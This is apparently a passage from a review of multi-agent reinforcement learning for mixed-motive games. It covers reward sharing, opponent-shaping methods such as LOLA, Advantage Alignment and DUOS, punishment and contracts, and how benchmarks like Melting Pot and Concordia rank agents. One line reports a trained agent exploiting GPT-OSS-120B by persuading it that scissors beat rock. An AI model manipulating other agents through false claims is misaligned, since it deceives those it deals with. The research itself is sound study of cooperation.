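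Giving an agent a smaller share of its partner's payoff may not be enough to make it cooperate. If its reward is a fraction s of its partner's payoff plus 1 − s of its own, the gradient with respect to its probability of cooperating is 5s − 1 − q, where q is the partner's probability of cooperating. Below s = 0.2 the agent always learns to defect, and above 0.4 it always learns to cooperate. In between, the game becomes chicken, in which each agent's best response is to do the opposite of its partner.

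In *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020) gave agents preferences about how rewards should be distributed, each expressed as an angle. An angle of 0° means that the agent should get all the reward, 45° that it should earn as much as the others do on average, and 90° that the others should get everything. The agent loses reward in proportion to the gap between its preferred angle and the angle of the actual distribution.

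The researchers trained populations of 30 agents, five of which played at a time. One game was Clean Up, in which someone has to clean the river. In the other, HarvestPatch, a patch of apples dies when someone eats its last apple. The highest possible equality score is again 1.

| Population | HarvestPatch: total reward | HarvestPatch: equality | Clean Up: total reward | Clean Up: equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
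| All 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| All 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| Mixed, average 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |
| All 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |

The pure altruists produced a lot, but a few received most of it. Since no agent gained from eating apples itself, most worked for the group while a minority specialised in eating. Mixed populations with a high average angle shared what they produced more evenly, and in Clean Up they also produced far more.

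McKee and colleagues attribute the advantage of mixed populations to their diversity, but the evidence is weak. They trained no uniform population at 75°, so the success of the mixed population with that average may come from being generous without being purely altruistic. At 45°, the only average they tested with both mixed and uniform populations, mixing made little difference.

This method assumes that agents can see each other's rewards. It also handles role changes badly, because the preference is about the group's average reward, regardless of how a particular co-player behaves. An agent with a preference of 75° will stay generous to a partner who has become a rival. Baker's agents, whose shared rewards changed between episodes, had more reason to learn whom to help.

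### Learning that anticipates learning

Foerster and colleagues changed the learning rule rather than the rewards. Their method, LOLA (learning with opponent-learning awareness), accounts for the partner's next learning step. An ordinary learner improves V₁(θ₁, θ₂), its expected return given both players' policy parameters, while a LOLA agent improves V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ is that step. Because Δθ₂ depends on θ₁, the agent can choose its own policy partly to influence what its partner learns. Researchers call this *opponent shaping*.

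In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that anticipates its partner's learning will cooperate even less. The partner's gradient is −(1 + p), where p is the agent's probability of cooperating, so the more the agent cooperates, the more its partner gains by defecting.

In the repeated game, the agent can make its cooperation depend on what the partner did before. If r is now the agent's own reciprocity, the partner's gradient is roughly γr(4 − q) − (1 + p). A higher r makes the partner learn to cooperate, which benefits the agent. If the partner's actions do not depend on the past, an ordinary learner gains nothing from reciprocating at a fixed overall rate of cooperation. LOLA gives an agent a selfish reason to learn reciprocity. Some earlier methods built reciprocity in by hand, for example by switching between a cooperative and a punishing policy. Foerster and colleagues thought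 this limited the methods' generality.

Two LOLA agents averaged −1.06 per round, close to the −1 for full cooperation, and usually learned tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the partner's last move. A separate comparison showed that each player had reason to adopt the method whatever the other did:

| | Partner learns independently | Partner uses LOLA |
|---|---|---|
| Agent learns independently | −1.99 | −1.54 |
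| Agent uses LOLA | −1.28 | −1.04 |

The researchers also tested Coin Game, in which two agents collect red and blue coins. An agent earns 1 point for any coin, but if it takes one of the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2 points. Independent learners took coins regardless of colour, while about 80 per cent of the coins that LOLA agents collected were their own colour. That share fell to about 60 per cent when they had to estimate each other's policies from behaviour.

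LOLA assumes that the agent knows how its partner learns. *COLA* (2022) points out that this assumption is false when two LOLA agents play each other, because each treats the other as an ordinary learner. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) adds that LOLA relies on noisy estimates and considers only the immediate effect on the partner's learning.

LOLA anticipates changes between episodes but does not directly predict a partner's change of role within an episode. The tit-for-tat policy it produces can still respond to such a change after one move, but only in games where betrayal is easy to recognise.

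### Reciprocity without simulating the partner

*Advantage Alignment*, by Duque and colleagues, achieves a similar effect at much lower cost. An action's *advantage* is how much better it turned out than the agent expected, which is what PPO learns from. Advantage Alignment replaces the agent's advantage A₁ at step t with

A₁(t) + βγ A₂(t) × Σₖ γᵗ⁻ᵏ A₁(k),

where A₂ is the partner's advantage, β sets the strength of the effect, and the sum runs over all earlier steps k. If the game has been going well for the agent, the extra term favours actions that help the partner. If it has been going badly, the term favours actions that hurt the partner.

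Suppose that βγ is 1 and that sharing would lower the agent's score by 1 point and raise its partner's by 1. If the agent's past advantages add up to 2, the modified advantage is −1 + 2 = 1, so the agent becomes more likely to share. If they add up to −2, the modified advantage is −1 − 2 = −3, and the agent becomes less likely to share.

The method did well in a seven-player game where apples stop growing back if players overharvest. Five copies of the trained agent played with two greedy agents. The copies averaged 1.63 on a scale where a random agent scores 0 and a strong selfish baseline scores 1, while no other method averaged more than 0.94. However, Duque and colleagues reported only the best of ten trained agents, so a typical one may do worse.

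Piche and colleagues, some of whom helped invent the method, adapted it to language models. To make credit assignment easier, they ran several games with the same random events and compared each return with the average of the others, so the comparison didn't depend on luck in those events. They also trained agents against earlier versions of themselves.

In Trust-and-Split, the full method earned 41.3 points per round. It earned 29.0 without the Advantage Alignment term and 27.0 without the comparison between matched games. Removing the earlier versions made no clear difference in that game, but in another bargaining game it lowered the score from 111.4 to 82.7, about the level of greedy play. This result fits the idea that agents lose useful skills when their training partners become too uniform, although it does not test forgetting directly.

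The researchers then froze a trained agent and tried to train a new one to exploit it, but the new agent learned to cooperate instead. In the same test, a new agent did learn to exploit GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model running with little reasoning, sometimes by persuading it that scissors beat rock.

The method is not yet reliable. Two of the eight runs with Qwen 2.5 ended in greedy play, and all three runs with Olmo 3 broke down. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) left Advantage Alignment out of their tournament in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* because their version failed to reproduce its published results.

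Lee and colleagues' own method, DUOS, learns how to update an agent's strategy. After each 20-round match, a network takes the agent's record of play as input and adjusts the agent's chance of cooperating after each possible outcome of a round. They trained this network over sequences of 100 matches to maximise the agent's average return. Once trained, the network doesn't need access to the opponent's policy or rewards.

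DUOS exploited an ordinary learner in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. By the end, the ordinary learner cooperated in 92.9 per cent of rounds and DUOS in only 16.4 per cent. When the researchers replayed the matches with DUOS fixed at its final policy from the start, the ordinary learner cooperated in only 14.1 per cent of rounds. DUOS must therefore have gained its advantage by changing its policy over time, which is good evidence that it was shaping what its opponent learned.

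Two copies of DUOS cooperated in 99.8 per cent of their final rounds, but the training credited both copies with the average of their returns whenever they played each other. As in the gradient example, sharing rewards removes the dilemma, so the result does not show that purely selfish training led to cooperation.

DUOS had the highest average score across five games, but in Coin Game it learned a rule almost identical to ordinary reinforcement learning. So far, it has succeeded at shaping opponents only in simple repeated games.

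### Punishment

A fine can also reverse the gradient. Suppose each of five players can contribute 1 unit to a pot, which the game triples and divides equally. A contributor gets back 0.6 of its own unit and so loses 0.4. If each of the other four players fines a non-contributor δ, contributing is worthwhile when 4δ is above 0.4, that is, when δ is above 0.1.

As in Diplomacy, though, punishing a co-player also hurts the punisher, so players would rather leave it to others. *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* (Tang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a method called APC. Each agent first trains a network to predict which of a co-player's possible actions would hurt the agent most. It then fines the co-player for choosing one of these actions, and fines more harmful actions more heavily. The agent punishes a co-player less often if past fines have not reduced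 its defections.

Tests in the five-player game roughly matched the calculation. With fines of 0.3 or more, the agents cooperated fully at every cost to the punisher tested, up to 1.4. With fines of 0.2, they cooperated only if the cost was 0.4 or less. APC also did better than the other methods in four more complex games, including Coin Game and a stag hunt. Replacing the trained detector with an untrained one reduced the total reward in the stag hunt from 19.0 to almost zero.

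When APC agents played each other, making them punish every detected defection barely changed their rewards, because they soon stopped defecting. Adapting when to punish mainly saves money against opponents that ignore fines.

APC does not explain why a selfish agent would choose to punish. A formula sets when the agent issues a fine and how large it is, and the agent cannot refuse, even though fining lowers its own reward. In several of the other methods, agents had to learn when to punish, and they mostly failed to do so effectively.

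The detector would have further problems if a partner became a rival. It stops learning once the agent starts training its policy, so it may miss new kinds of betrayal. It also flags harm whether or not anyone has broken an agreement, so it could classify a rival who wins a fair race for a diamond as a defector.

The rule for giving up on ineffective fines is also slow, because it gives all past periods equal weight. If a partner cooperates for 20 periods and then defects permanently, the agent will still be punishing half of the partner's defections 20 periods later. Giving recent periods more weight would make the rule faster.

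### Contracts

Binding contracts can change incentives in a similar way, but they require the players' consent. In the prisoner's dilemma above, defecting never gains a player more than 2 points, so a contract that fines players more than 2 points for each defection makes cooperation the better choice whatever the partner does.

The best evidence comes from Hughes and colleagues' Gifting game, where agents formed alliances once they could sign contracts.

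Contracts suit changing roles because they can specify when an obligation ends. In the zombie example, if the diamond is worth 4 points, staying is worth 2.7 and slipping away is worth 3.0, so a player does best to abandon its partner. A fine of more than 0.3 for leaving before dawn would keep both players in the fight and still let them race afterwards.

Fining players for desertion requires someone who can recognise desertion and collect the fine, even from unwilling players. The players must also agree on terms, which raises the problem of the concert game again.

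### Varied co-players

Agents may learn to cooperate without contracts or fines if they train with a sufficiently varied population. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* describes agents that played half their episodes of the repeated prisoner's dilemma against another learning agent and half against simple opponents with randomly chosen rates of cooperation. The agents had to work out who they were facing from the moves, and they learned to cooperate with each other.

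The agents learned to defect when the researchers removed the simple opponents, and also when the researchers kept the mix of opponents but told the agents who they were facing. The mix therefore seems to help by forcing agents to adapt during an episode.

Such agents are vulnerable to extortion, but extortion can also lead to cooperation. When the researchers paired two agents that had each learned to extort others, each made the other more cooperative, and further training moved both towards full cooperation. Cooperation was less stable with a standard actor-critic algorithm, and some pairs later returned to mutual defection.

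Training with varied co-players is promising for games with changing roles because agents practise responding to both helpful and hostile behaviour. But the simple opponents in this experiment followed the same rule throughout an episode. To prepare agents for betrayal, researchers could add co-players that cooperate for a while and then turn against them, at different times and for different reasons. The agents might still fail with kinds of co-player they didn't train with.

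### An easier game?

Reward sharing, fines and contracts all change the agents' rewards, so one objection is that they solve an easier game. If both players in a prisoner's dilemma receive the average payoff, for example, their interests no longer conflict.

McKee and colleagues justify changing an agent's rewards with interdependence theory, from social psychology. According to the theory, people act on an "effective matrix" that combines the game's payoffs with how much they care about other people's outcomes. On this view, changing an agent's rewards is a way to model how people escape social dilemmas. Researchers can also check whether the change worked by scoring the agents on the original rewards, as both McKee and colleagues and Tang and colleagues did.

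This is a good reply if one organisation trains all the agents. If they have different owners, each owner must decide whether to use an agent that takes the others' interests into account. The table illustrates the stakes with Piche and colleagues' results for Trust-and-Split, given as the points per round that an agent earned against each kind of opponent.

| Agent | Against shared-reward agent | Against selfish agent | Against Advantage Alignment agent |
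|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on shared rewards | 49.9 | 17.5 | 37.1 |
| Trained selfishly | 50.6 | 27.5 | 30.0 |
| Trained with Advantage Alignment | 44.9 | 26.2 | 41.6 |

Suppose two owners can choose only between shared-reward and selfish agents. A selfish agent earns more whatever the other owner chooses, but both owners do better if both choose shared-reward agents than if both choose selfish ones. The owners therefore face a prisoner's dilemma themselves. Exploiting a shared-reward agent earns only 0.7 points more than cooperating with one, so the owners have little to gain from greed, but they have a strong reason to fear being exploited.

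Owners choosing between a selfish agent and Advantage Alignment face a stag hunt. Compared with a selfish agent facing the same opponent, Advantage Alignment earns 11.6 points more when the opponent also uses it and 1.3 points less when the opponent is selfish. It is the better choice if more than about one in ten opponents also use it. The exact threshold is uncertain because scores varied a lot between training runs, but owners clearly need much less trust in each other to choose a reciprocating agent than to choose one trained on shared rewards.

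Advantage Alignment requires access to the other agent's advantages during training. An owner can get around this by training against copies of its own agent, as Piche and colleagues did. The risk is that real rivals may have different goals from the copies.

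## Evaluating agents whose scores depend on the other players

In Trust-and-Split, an agent trained on shared rewards did well with a partner like itself and badly with a selfish one. Each score depends on both the agent and its partner, so neither measures the agent alone. Comparing agents in a mixed-motive game therefore requires choosing their co-players, and that choice can determine which agent scores higher.

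### How the partners decide the ranking

Take again the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. One agent always cooperates and another always defects. Each plays ten rounds with a partner who either always cooperates or plays tit-for-tat, and earns the following totals:

| | Partner always cooperates | Partner plays tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent always cooperates** | 30 | 30 |
| **Agent always defects** | 50 | 14 |

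The defector gets 5 points from a tit-for-tat player in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine. If a share x of the partners always cooperate, it averages

50x + 14(1 − x) = 14 + 36x,

which is more than 30 when x is above 4/9. If 40 per cent of the partners always cooperate, the cooperative agent leads by 30 to 28.4. If half of them do, the defector leads by 32 to 30, although neither agent has changed.

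The share of unconditional cooperators the defector needs among its partners also depends on the length of the game, rising from a quarter with three rounds to about half in very long games.

An average score hides how much an agent's results depend on its partners. Someone who reads only that the defector averaged 32 and the cooperator 30 might choose the defector for a setting full of tit-for-tat players, where it would earn less than half as much as the cooperator. Publishing the whole table avoids this problem, because readers can then weight the scores by the mix of partners they expect to meet.

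### What Elo ratings leave out

Many researchers rank agents by Elo ratings, a system from chess. Each agent has a single number, which rises after a win and falls after a loss. An agent rated d points above its opponent should win a share 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) of their games, or about 64 per cent when d is 100.

Rating players by their wins works badly in a prisoner's dilemma if the winner of a match is whoever gets more points. The constant defector beats the unconditional cooperator by 50 to 0 and the tit-for-tat player by 14 to 9, while the other two draw at 30 each. The defector therefore gets the highest rating even in a population of almost all tit-for-tat players, although they earn 30 points in each match with each other and the defector earns only 14 in each match with them. Tit-for-tat can never win a match because it never defects more often than its partner.

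Organisers can calculate Elo ratings by comparing what two agents earned with the same partners and counting the higher earner as the winner, but Elo ignores the size of the difference. The defector wins every comparison when the partner is an unconditional cooperator and loses every comparison when the partner plays tit-for-tat, so it leads on Elo when more than half of the partners always cooperate. It leads on average points from 4/9, or about 44 per cent. If 47 per cent of partners always cooperate, the defector leads on average points but trails on Elo.

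A single rating also can't represent a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond the high score* that many rating methods are sensitive to such cycles because they rely on averaging. In a tournament between one rock, one paper and one scissors, all three end with the same rating, so Elo predicts an even match between any two of them. If two more copies of rock enter, paper wins three of its four matches and moves to the top without having improved.

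One alternative, Nash averaging, treats the choice of agent as a game in itself. It finds a mix of agents that no other agent can beat on average, and scores every agent against that mix. Extra copies of rock make no difference, and all the agents tie. But if the agent with more points wins each prisoner's dilemma match, the mix consists entirely of constant defectors, so this method has the same problem as Elo.

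### Melting Pot

Melting Pot, a suite of test games from DeepMind, makes the choice of co-players an explicit part of the test. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* explains why with the example of a self-driving car manufacturer that can't know whether its cars will be a small minority on the road or the majority. The cars have to work in both cases, and among drivers they have never encountered.

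A test has the following steps:

1. Researchers pick a *substrate*, which is a game world with its map, objects and rules but without any players. They can train agents in it for as long as they like and by any method.
2. The trained agents form the *focal population*, which is the group under test.
3. The designers of the benchmark prepare a *background population* of co-players that the focal agents have never met.
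4. They combine the substrate and the background population into a *scenario*, which also sets how many players come from each population.
5. The software fills the focal places by drawing agents at random from the focal population. These agents can remember what happens during an episode, but their training is over.
6. The score is the average return of the focal players.

If cᵢ is 1 for a focal player and 0 for a background player, and m is the number of focal players, the score is

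(1/m) Σᵢ cᵢ E[Rᵢ],

where Rᵢ is the total reward of player i. Because the software draws the agents at random, a team can't rely on one particular agent to do one particular job. Agents have to divide the work after they meet.

When focal players are the majority, the scenario is a *resident* test, which mostly shows how well they get on with each other when a few strangers join them. When they are the minority, it is a *visitor* test, which shows whether they can fit in with strangers. In a *universalisation* test, copies of a single agent fill every place.

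The ten-round game shows why one kind of test is not enough. Suppose that eight players each play ten rounds with every other player. The table gives a focal player's average points per partner:

| Test | Focal agents always cooperate | Focal agents always defect |
|---|---|---|
| Visitor: one focal agent, seven background cooperators | 30 | 50 |
| Resident: seven focal agents, one background cooperator | 30 | 15.7 |
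| Universalisation: eight copies of one agent | 30 | 10 |

Exploiting other players raises an agent's score in the visitor test and lowers it in the other two. Melting Pot has an eight-player prisoner's dilemma with these payoffs, and two of its scenarios have the same numbers of focal and background players as the first two rows. The Melting Pot game is more complicated because players first collect objects that stand for cooperating or defecting, and then choose whom to confront.

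The visiting defector also lowers the background players' average from 30 to 25.7 points per partner, but the main score doesn't include this drop. The designers suggest also measuring the background players' returns and how equally they share any gain or loss. Equality is one of the group measures from the 2017 orchard study.

*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) enlarged the suite to more than 50 substrates and 250 scenarios. Some of its background players combine a network trained to pursue several simple goals with a program that switches between those goals. In Clean Up, for example, one such player cleans the river only while others are cleaning it.

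Because points aren't comparable across games, the returns in each scenario were rescaled so that the worst agent scored 0 and the best scored 1. The best was usually an agent trained on the test scenario itself. The rescaled scores can be misleading. In Coins, random play loses so many points that every trained agent seemed to do well, although none had learned to cooperate. In one cooking scenario, the random agent did best because it stayed out of the way of its competent partners.

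Agents trained on their own rewards did better on average than agents trained on shared ones. In Clean Up, however, only agents trained on shared rewards did significantly better than random play.

### The 2023 contest

AIcrowd, a platform for machine-learning competitions, hosted a Melting Pot contest in 2023. It used four substrates, which the teams knew in advance. These were Clean Up, the eight-player prisoner's dilemma, a berry-growing game in which everyone gains if one colour takes over but players disagree about which, and a game in which players start in separate rooms and can break into each other's territory. Teams submitted a separate population for each substrate.

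Twenty-three teams took part, and the organisers tested the final entries on 51 scenarios that the teams had not seen. In each scenario, a score of 0 matched the worst of Melting Pot's reference agents and 1 matched the best. An entry's final score was its average over the four substrates. Each team could submit up to three entries, and only its best counted. Entries averaged about 1.2, so they typically did better than the best reference agent.

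Scores had no upper limit, which gave teams a reason to specialise. If the reference agents earned between 10 and 12 points in a scenario, an entry that earned 20 there would score 5, which could make up for poor results in several other scenarios.

The winner had a hard-coded policy tailored to the particular substrates, according to the contest report that Tešić and colleagues cite. Tešić and colleagues reanalysed the results to find out what the high scorers were good at. The organisers had labelled each scenario with the cooperative abilities it required, such as reciprocity, forgiveness or following a convention. Three of the 16 labels duplicated others. Tešić and colleagues kept the seven distinct labels that were associated with lower scores, reasoning that requiring an ability should make a scenario harder.

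Their model predicts an entry's score in a scenario by multiplying seven numbers, one for each label. If the scenario has the label, the number is the entry's estimated ability to meet that demand. If the scenario lacks the label, the number is the entry's *base chance*, which is the same for every missing label. The researchers fitted the model separately to each entry and compared only the entries whose scores it predicted reasonably well.

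Higher-scoring entries had clearly higher base chances, but some lower-scoring entries had higher estimated abilities in reciprocity and in following conventions. Tešić and colleagues conclude that leading teams may have gained much of their advantage in scenarios that did not require cooperation.

The evidence for this is weaker than it appears, because the base chance affects nearly every prediction. In a scenario with none of the seven labels, an entry with a base chance of 0.95 has a predicted score of 0.95⁷, or 0.70, while an entry with a base chance of 0.9 has a predicted score of 0.48. If the scenario has one label and both entries have an ability of 0.8 for it, the predictions are 0.59 and 0.43, so the entry with the higher base chance is still predicted to do better. A high base chance could therefore just mean that an entry plays well in general, a possibility Tešić and colleagues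 also mention. A scenario with none of the seven labels may also still offer opportunities to cooperate, because it may have one of the labels they dropped.

The contest shows that an entrant can win without a general ability to cooperate. The new scenarios were set in four known worlds, and a person who knows a world well can write good rules for it. This is a weakness of the contest's design more than of the protocol, and organisers could correct it by keeping some worlds secret as well as the scenarios. The result doesn't show that the winner was uncooperative, since hand-written rules can include reciprocity, as tit-for-tat does in a single line.

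### Concordia

*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports on a similar contest for language-model agents, held in 2024. Concordia is a text-based simulator in which agents write what they want to do and a "game master", also run by a language model, decides what happens. The contest had 197 participants, and 25 teams submitted a final agent.

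There were five substrates:

- friends choosing a pub, when some pubs may unexpectedly be closed
- merchants haggling over fruit
- workers deciding whether to strike for higher wages
- two villages negotiating an alliance against raiders
- a reality show whose contestants play prisoner's dilemmas, stag hunts and games of chicken, with time to talk beforehand

The organisers chose most of the background players so that an agent could do well only by finding opportunities for mutual gain. They also included some uncooperative players to test whether agents would adapt. All the agents ran on Gemma 2 9B, a small and now very outdated model. Teams wrote only the code around it, such as its memory and the questions used to prompt it, so the contest compared ways of directing one model.

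On 14 unseen scenarios, agents averaged 0.426 on a scale from the lowest possible score to the highest. Only five agents did significantly better than the organisers' baseline, called the rational agent. Expected scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower in scenarios that required persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. The organisers had labelled the scenarios with these requirements before the contest, so the scores could not have influenced the labels.

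In the first stage, agents played with co-players that the organisers had written. The five agents with the highest Elo ratings then played each other and the baseline. The table gives their ratings, with their places in brackets.

| Agent's team | First stage, 26 agents | Final, 6 agents |
|---|---|---|
| in2ai | 1588 (1st) | 1433 (6th) |
| fluffy | 1577 (2nd) | 1538 (2nd) |
| SSCT | 1566 (3rd) | 1476 (4th) |
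| taehun | 1564 (4th) | 1561 (1st) |
| hgyun | 1562 (5th) | 1533 (3rd) |
| Baseline | 1477 (16th) | 1459 (5th) |

The leader of the first stage came last in the final. Its first rating implied that it would do better than the baseline about 65 per cent of the time, and its second implied 46 per cent.

One would expect this reversal if in2ai's agent was good at dealing with the organisers' characters but not with other strong agents. Chance may also have contributed. The top five were within 26 points of each other in the first stage, and a 26-point gap corresponds to the higher-rated agent winning 54 per cent of the time. Smith and colleagues warn that Elo is unstable when agents are this close. Repeating the final with new random events would show how much of the reversal was due to the change in the other players.

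Even with the same games and co-players, the ranking depended on how the organisers combined the results. When they applied four other methods to the first-stage results, the eventual winner came second under one, which counts how many rivals each agent beats, and thirteenth under another, which treats every run as a separate election.

### When the rewards change

Changing the reward can alter a ranking of agents as much as changing the co-players can. In *Coopetition-Gym v1*, Pant and Yu (2026) tested 16 learning algorithms on 20 games about "coopetition", a business term for cooperating and competing with the same firm at once. At each step, an agent chooses a single number for how much to contribute to the relationship. Four games imitate real cases, including Samsung and Sony's joint production of LCD panels and Apple's App Store.

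Pant and Yu trained every algorithm under three kinds of reward. With private rewards, an agent receives only its own payoff. With integrated rewards, it also receives a share of each partner's payoff, with larger shares for partners it depends on more. With cooperative rewards, every agent receives the average payoff.

In the App Store game, the best of seven independent learning algorithms was 8.1 per cent ahead of the best of nine that use centralised training when rewards were private. It was 1.7 per cent behind with integrated rewards and 3.5 per cent behind with cooperative ones. A test with only one kind of reward could therefore have favoured either approach.

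The leading approach changed between private and integrated rewards in 11 of the 20 games, close to the ten changes expected if a coin toss decided the leader each time. The direction of the changes is slightly better evidence. In nine of the eleven, including the App Store game, centralised training gained the lead when partners' payoffs counted. An imbalance at least that large, in either direction, would happen by chance about 7 per cent of the time.

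The type of game had a clearer effect. With integrated rewards, independent learning was 7.7 per cent ahead in games about building trust and 11.8 per cent ahead in games about contributing to a group effort. Centralised training was 4.8 per cent ahead in games where the firms' contributions complement each other. In games about reciprocity, the difference was too small to be sure of.

In a six-agent game modelled on the open-source Apache project, three related algorithms broke down numerically in all 78 runs with integrated or cooperative rewards but completed 35 of 39 runs with private rewards. In a follow-up with shorter runs, where learning began earlier, the same algorithms failed with all three kinds of reward, so the choice of reward was not the only cause.

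Rankings can change with the reward without contradicting each other, because agents with different rewards have different goals. Researchers can find out which reward produces the most useful agents by scoring all the agents on their private payoffs, much as McKee and colleagues did.

### What a test of changing roles would need

A ranking of this kind doesn't show how an agent copes when a partner becomes a rival during a game. To test this, an experimenter needs a partner that switches at a time the experimenter knows but the agent can't predict. The experimenter could then measure how long the agent takes to notice, how much it loses while the partner exploits it, and whether it cooperates again once the partner does.

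The total return is a poor substitute for these measurements. Suppose a partner in the prisoner's dilemma is friendly for ten rounds, hostile for ten and friendly for another ten. It always defects when hostile. When friendly, one version of the partner always cooperates, while the other cooperates in the first round of each friendly period and then plays tit-for-tat. The table gives the totals for five simple agents. The "unforgiving" agent cooperates until its partner first defects and then always defects, while tit-for-two-tats defects only after two defections in a row.

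| Agent | Friendly partner always cooperates | Friendly partner plays tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|
| Always defects | 110 | 38 |
| Unforgiving | 89 | 53 |
| Tit-for-tat | 71 | 64 |
| Tit-for-two-tats | 70 | 67 |
| Always cooperates | 60 | 60 |

With the first partner, the agent that ignores its partner does best, and the unforgiving agent does better than either agent that makes peace. With the second partner, the agent that ignores its partner and the unforgiving agent come last. A test that uses total return should therefore include partners that, at least while friendly, respond to bad treatment.

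The separate measurements are more informative. Tit-for-tat loses only one round to the betrayal, but when the second partner becomes friendly again, the two take turns defecting indefinitely. Tit-for-two-tats takes one round longer to respond to the betrayal but restores steady cooperation after two rounds. Which agent is better depends on how often partners turn hostile and how often they become friendly again.

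An agent may change its behaviour for reasons unrelated to its partner, so measuring how long it takes to notice a betrayal requires a comparison. The experimenter can run each episode twice with the same random events, once with the partner switching to betrayal and once without, and record when the agent's actions first differ between the two runs. The runs without a switch also show how often the agent turns against a loyal partner by mistake. Without that check, an agent that treats every partner as disloyal would seem to notice betrayals instantly.

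An agent can notice a change and be right to wait before responding, as in Pig Chase, so the experimenter should compare its delay with that of a player who responds as well as possible to the same evidence. Researchers can also ask a language model at each step what its partner is doing, but its next action may not depend on its answer.

Finally, the test needs to control for skill at the game. Suppose agent A collects 80 units of food beside a partner that is always friendly and 40 beside one that is always hostile, while agent B collects 40 and 20. Now suppose the partner turns hostile halfway through. If the two halves simply add up, A should collect 60 units and B should collect 30, provided they adapt at once. If A collects 48 and B collects 29, A has the higher total but falls 20 per cent short of its expected total, compared with 3 per cent for B. Alem's separate scores for coordination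 and ordinary tasks serve a similar purpose, but its agents have little reason to betray each other.

### What existing benchmarks measure

Melting Pot comes closest to such a test. In one scenario of its two-player prisoner's dilemma, the partner cooperates for a while and then defects, and a scenario of its game of chicken has a similar switch. In other scenarios, the partner starts by defecting but switches to tit-for-tat if the agent punishes it, which tests whether an agent can win over a hostile partner. In some coordination games, all seven co-players change from one convention to another, which changes what the agent should do but doesn't make anyone a rival.

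In these scenarios, the benchmark measures an agent's returns, not how long it takes to notice the partner's change or restore cooperation. Agapiou and colleagues recommend tit-for-tat or permanent retaliation against the partner that switches to defection. But if the partner switches at a set time regardless of what the agent does, constant defection earns more than either, as in the first column of the table. Researchers could get better measurements from the same scenarios by recording when the partner switches and what the agent does next.

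The 2023 contest used the eight-player prisoner's dilemma instead. In its published scenarios, some co-players turn hostile, but only after someone has defected against them.

Concordia's reality show scenario moves between games with different incentives, so an experimenter could compare how agents behave before and after each change. The contest scores do not separate agents' responses to these changes from the rest of their performance. All agents ran on the same language model, which removed one source of differences in skill, but the code around the model could still make some agents better players than others.

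Pant and Yu tested late betrayal. One agent contributed half of its endowment, then stopped contributing at one of nine points between the middle and the end of the episode. It did not gain at its partners' expense in any of 504 tests. Reducing its contribution gradually over the last fifth of the episode produced a gain in six of the 20 games, but never more than 0.41 per cent. All the agents in these tests followed fixed instructions, so the results show whether the games reward betrayal but not whether a trained agent would notice it. They also suggest that these games, as they stand, are poorly suited to studying betrayal, because the traitor has almost nothing to gain.

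*CooT* replaced an agent's cooking partner without warning and measured how long the agent took to recover, but the old and new partners both shared the agent's goal.

### Scripted and real betrayals

One objection to such tests is that a real partner usually turns hostile because it has something to gain, whereas a scripted one just follows its program. An agent that pays attention to motives might become careful when its partner gets close to an exit or a diamond, but that caution doesn't help if the partner switches at a random moment. Scripted tests may therefore underestimate such an agent. They may also make betrayal look easier to handle than it is, because a real traitor can hide its intentions until its victim is most exposed. In real play, the victim's own behaviour may also provoke the switch, which can't happen on a fixed timetable.

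Announcing the switch makes the test even less realistic, since the agent no longer has to detect it, but the result is useful for comparison. If an agent loses 9 points when its partner switches without warning and 2 when the experimenter announces the switch, then it lost about 7 of the points because it didn't know about the switch. An agent that loses 9 points either way doesn't know how to respond to the switch.

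Experimenters can make switches more realistic by changing the partner's incentives and letting it choose how to respond. For example, at a random time they could add a diamond that only one player can take, and let a trained partner decide whether and when to betray the agent. They would know exactly when the incentive changed, and could estimate when the partner changed by testing saved copies of it in the same situation. However, the partner would react differently to each agent, so no two agents would face quite the same betrayal, and a fair comparison would take many more episodes.

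Fixed scripts are also weak tests because entrants who know how they work can write rules for them, as the hard-coded winner of the Melting Pot contest illustrates. If every partner turns hostile halfway through, an agent that expects this could get an excellent score without watching its partner. The timing and style of the switches should therefore vary, and some partners should keep cooperating to the end.

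Researchers can check whether scripted tests are good enough by ranking a set of agents twice, once by their losses to scripted partners and once by their losses to partners that choose when to betray them, as players do in *Cooperate to Compete*. If the two rankings mostly agree, the scripted test can replace the realistic one and is easier to run. If they don't, the scripted test may still help researchers find out why an agent fails, but not predict which agents will cope with a real traitor.
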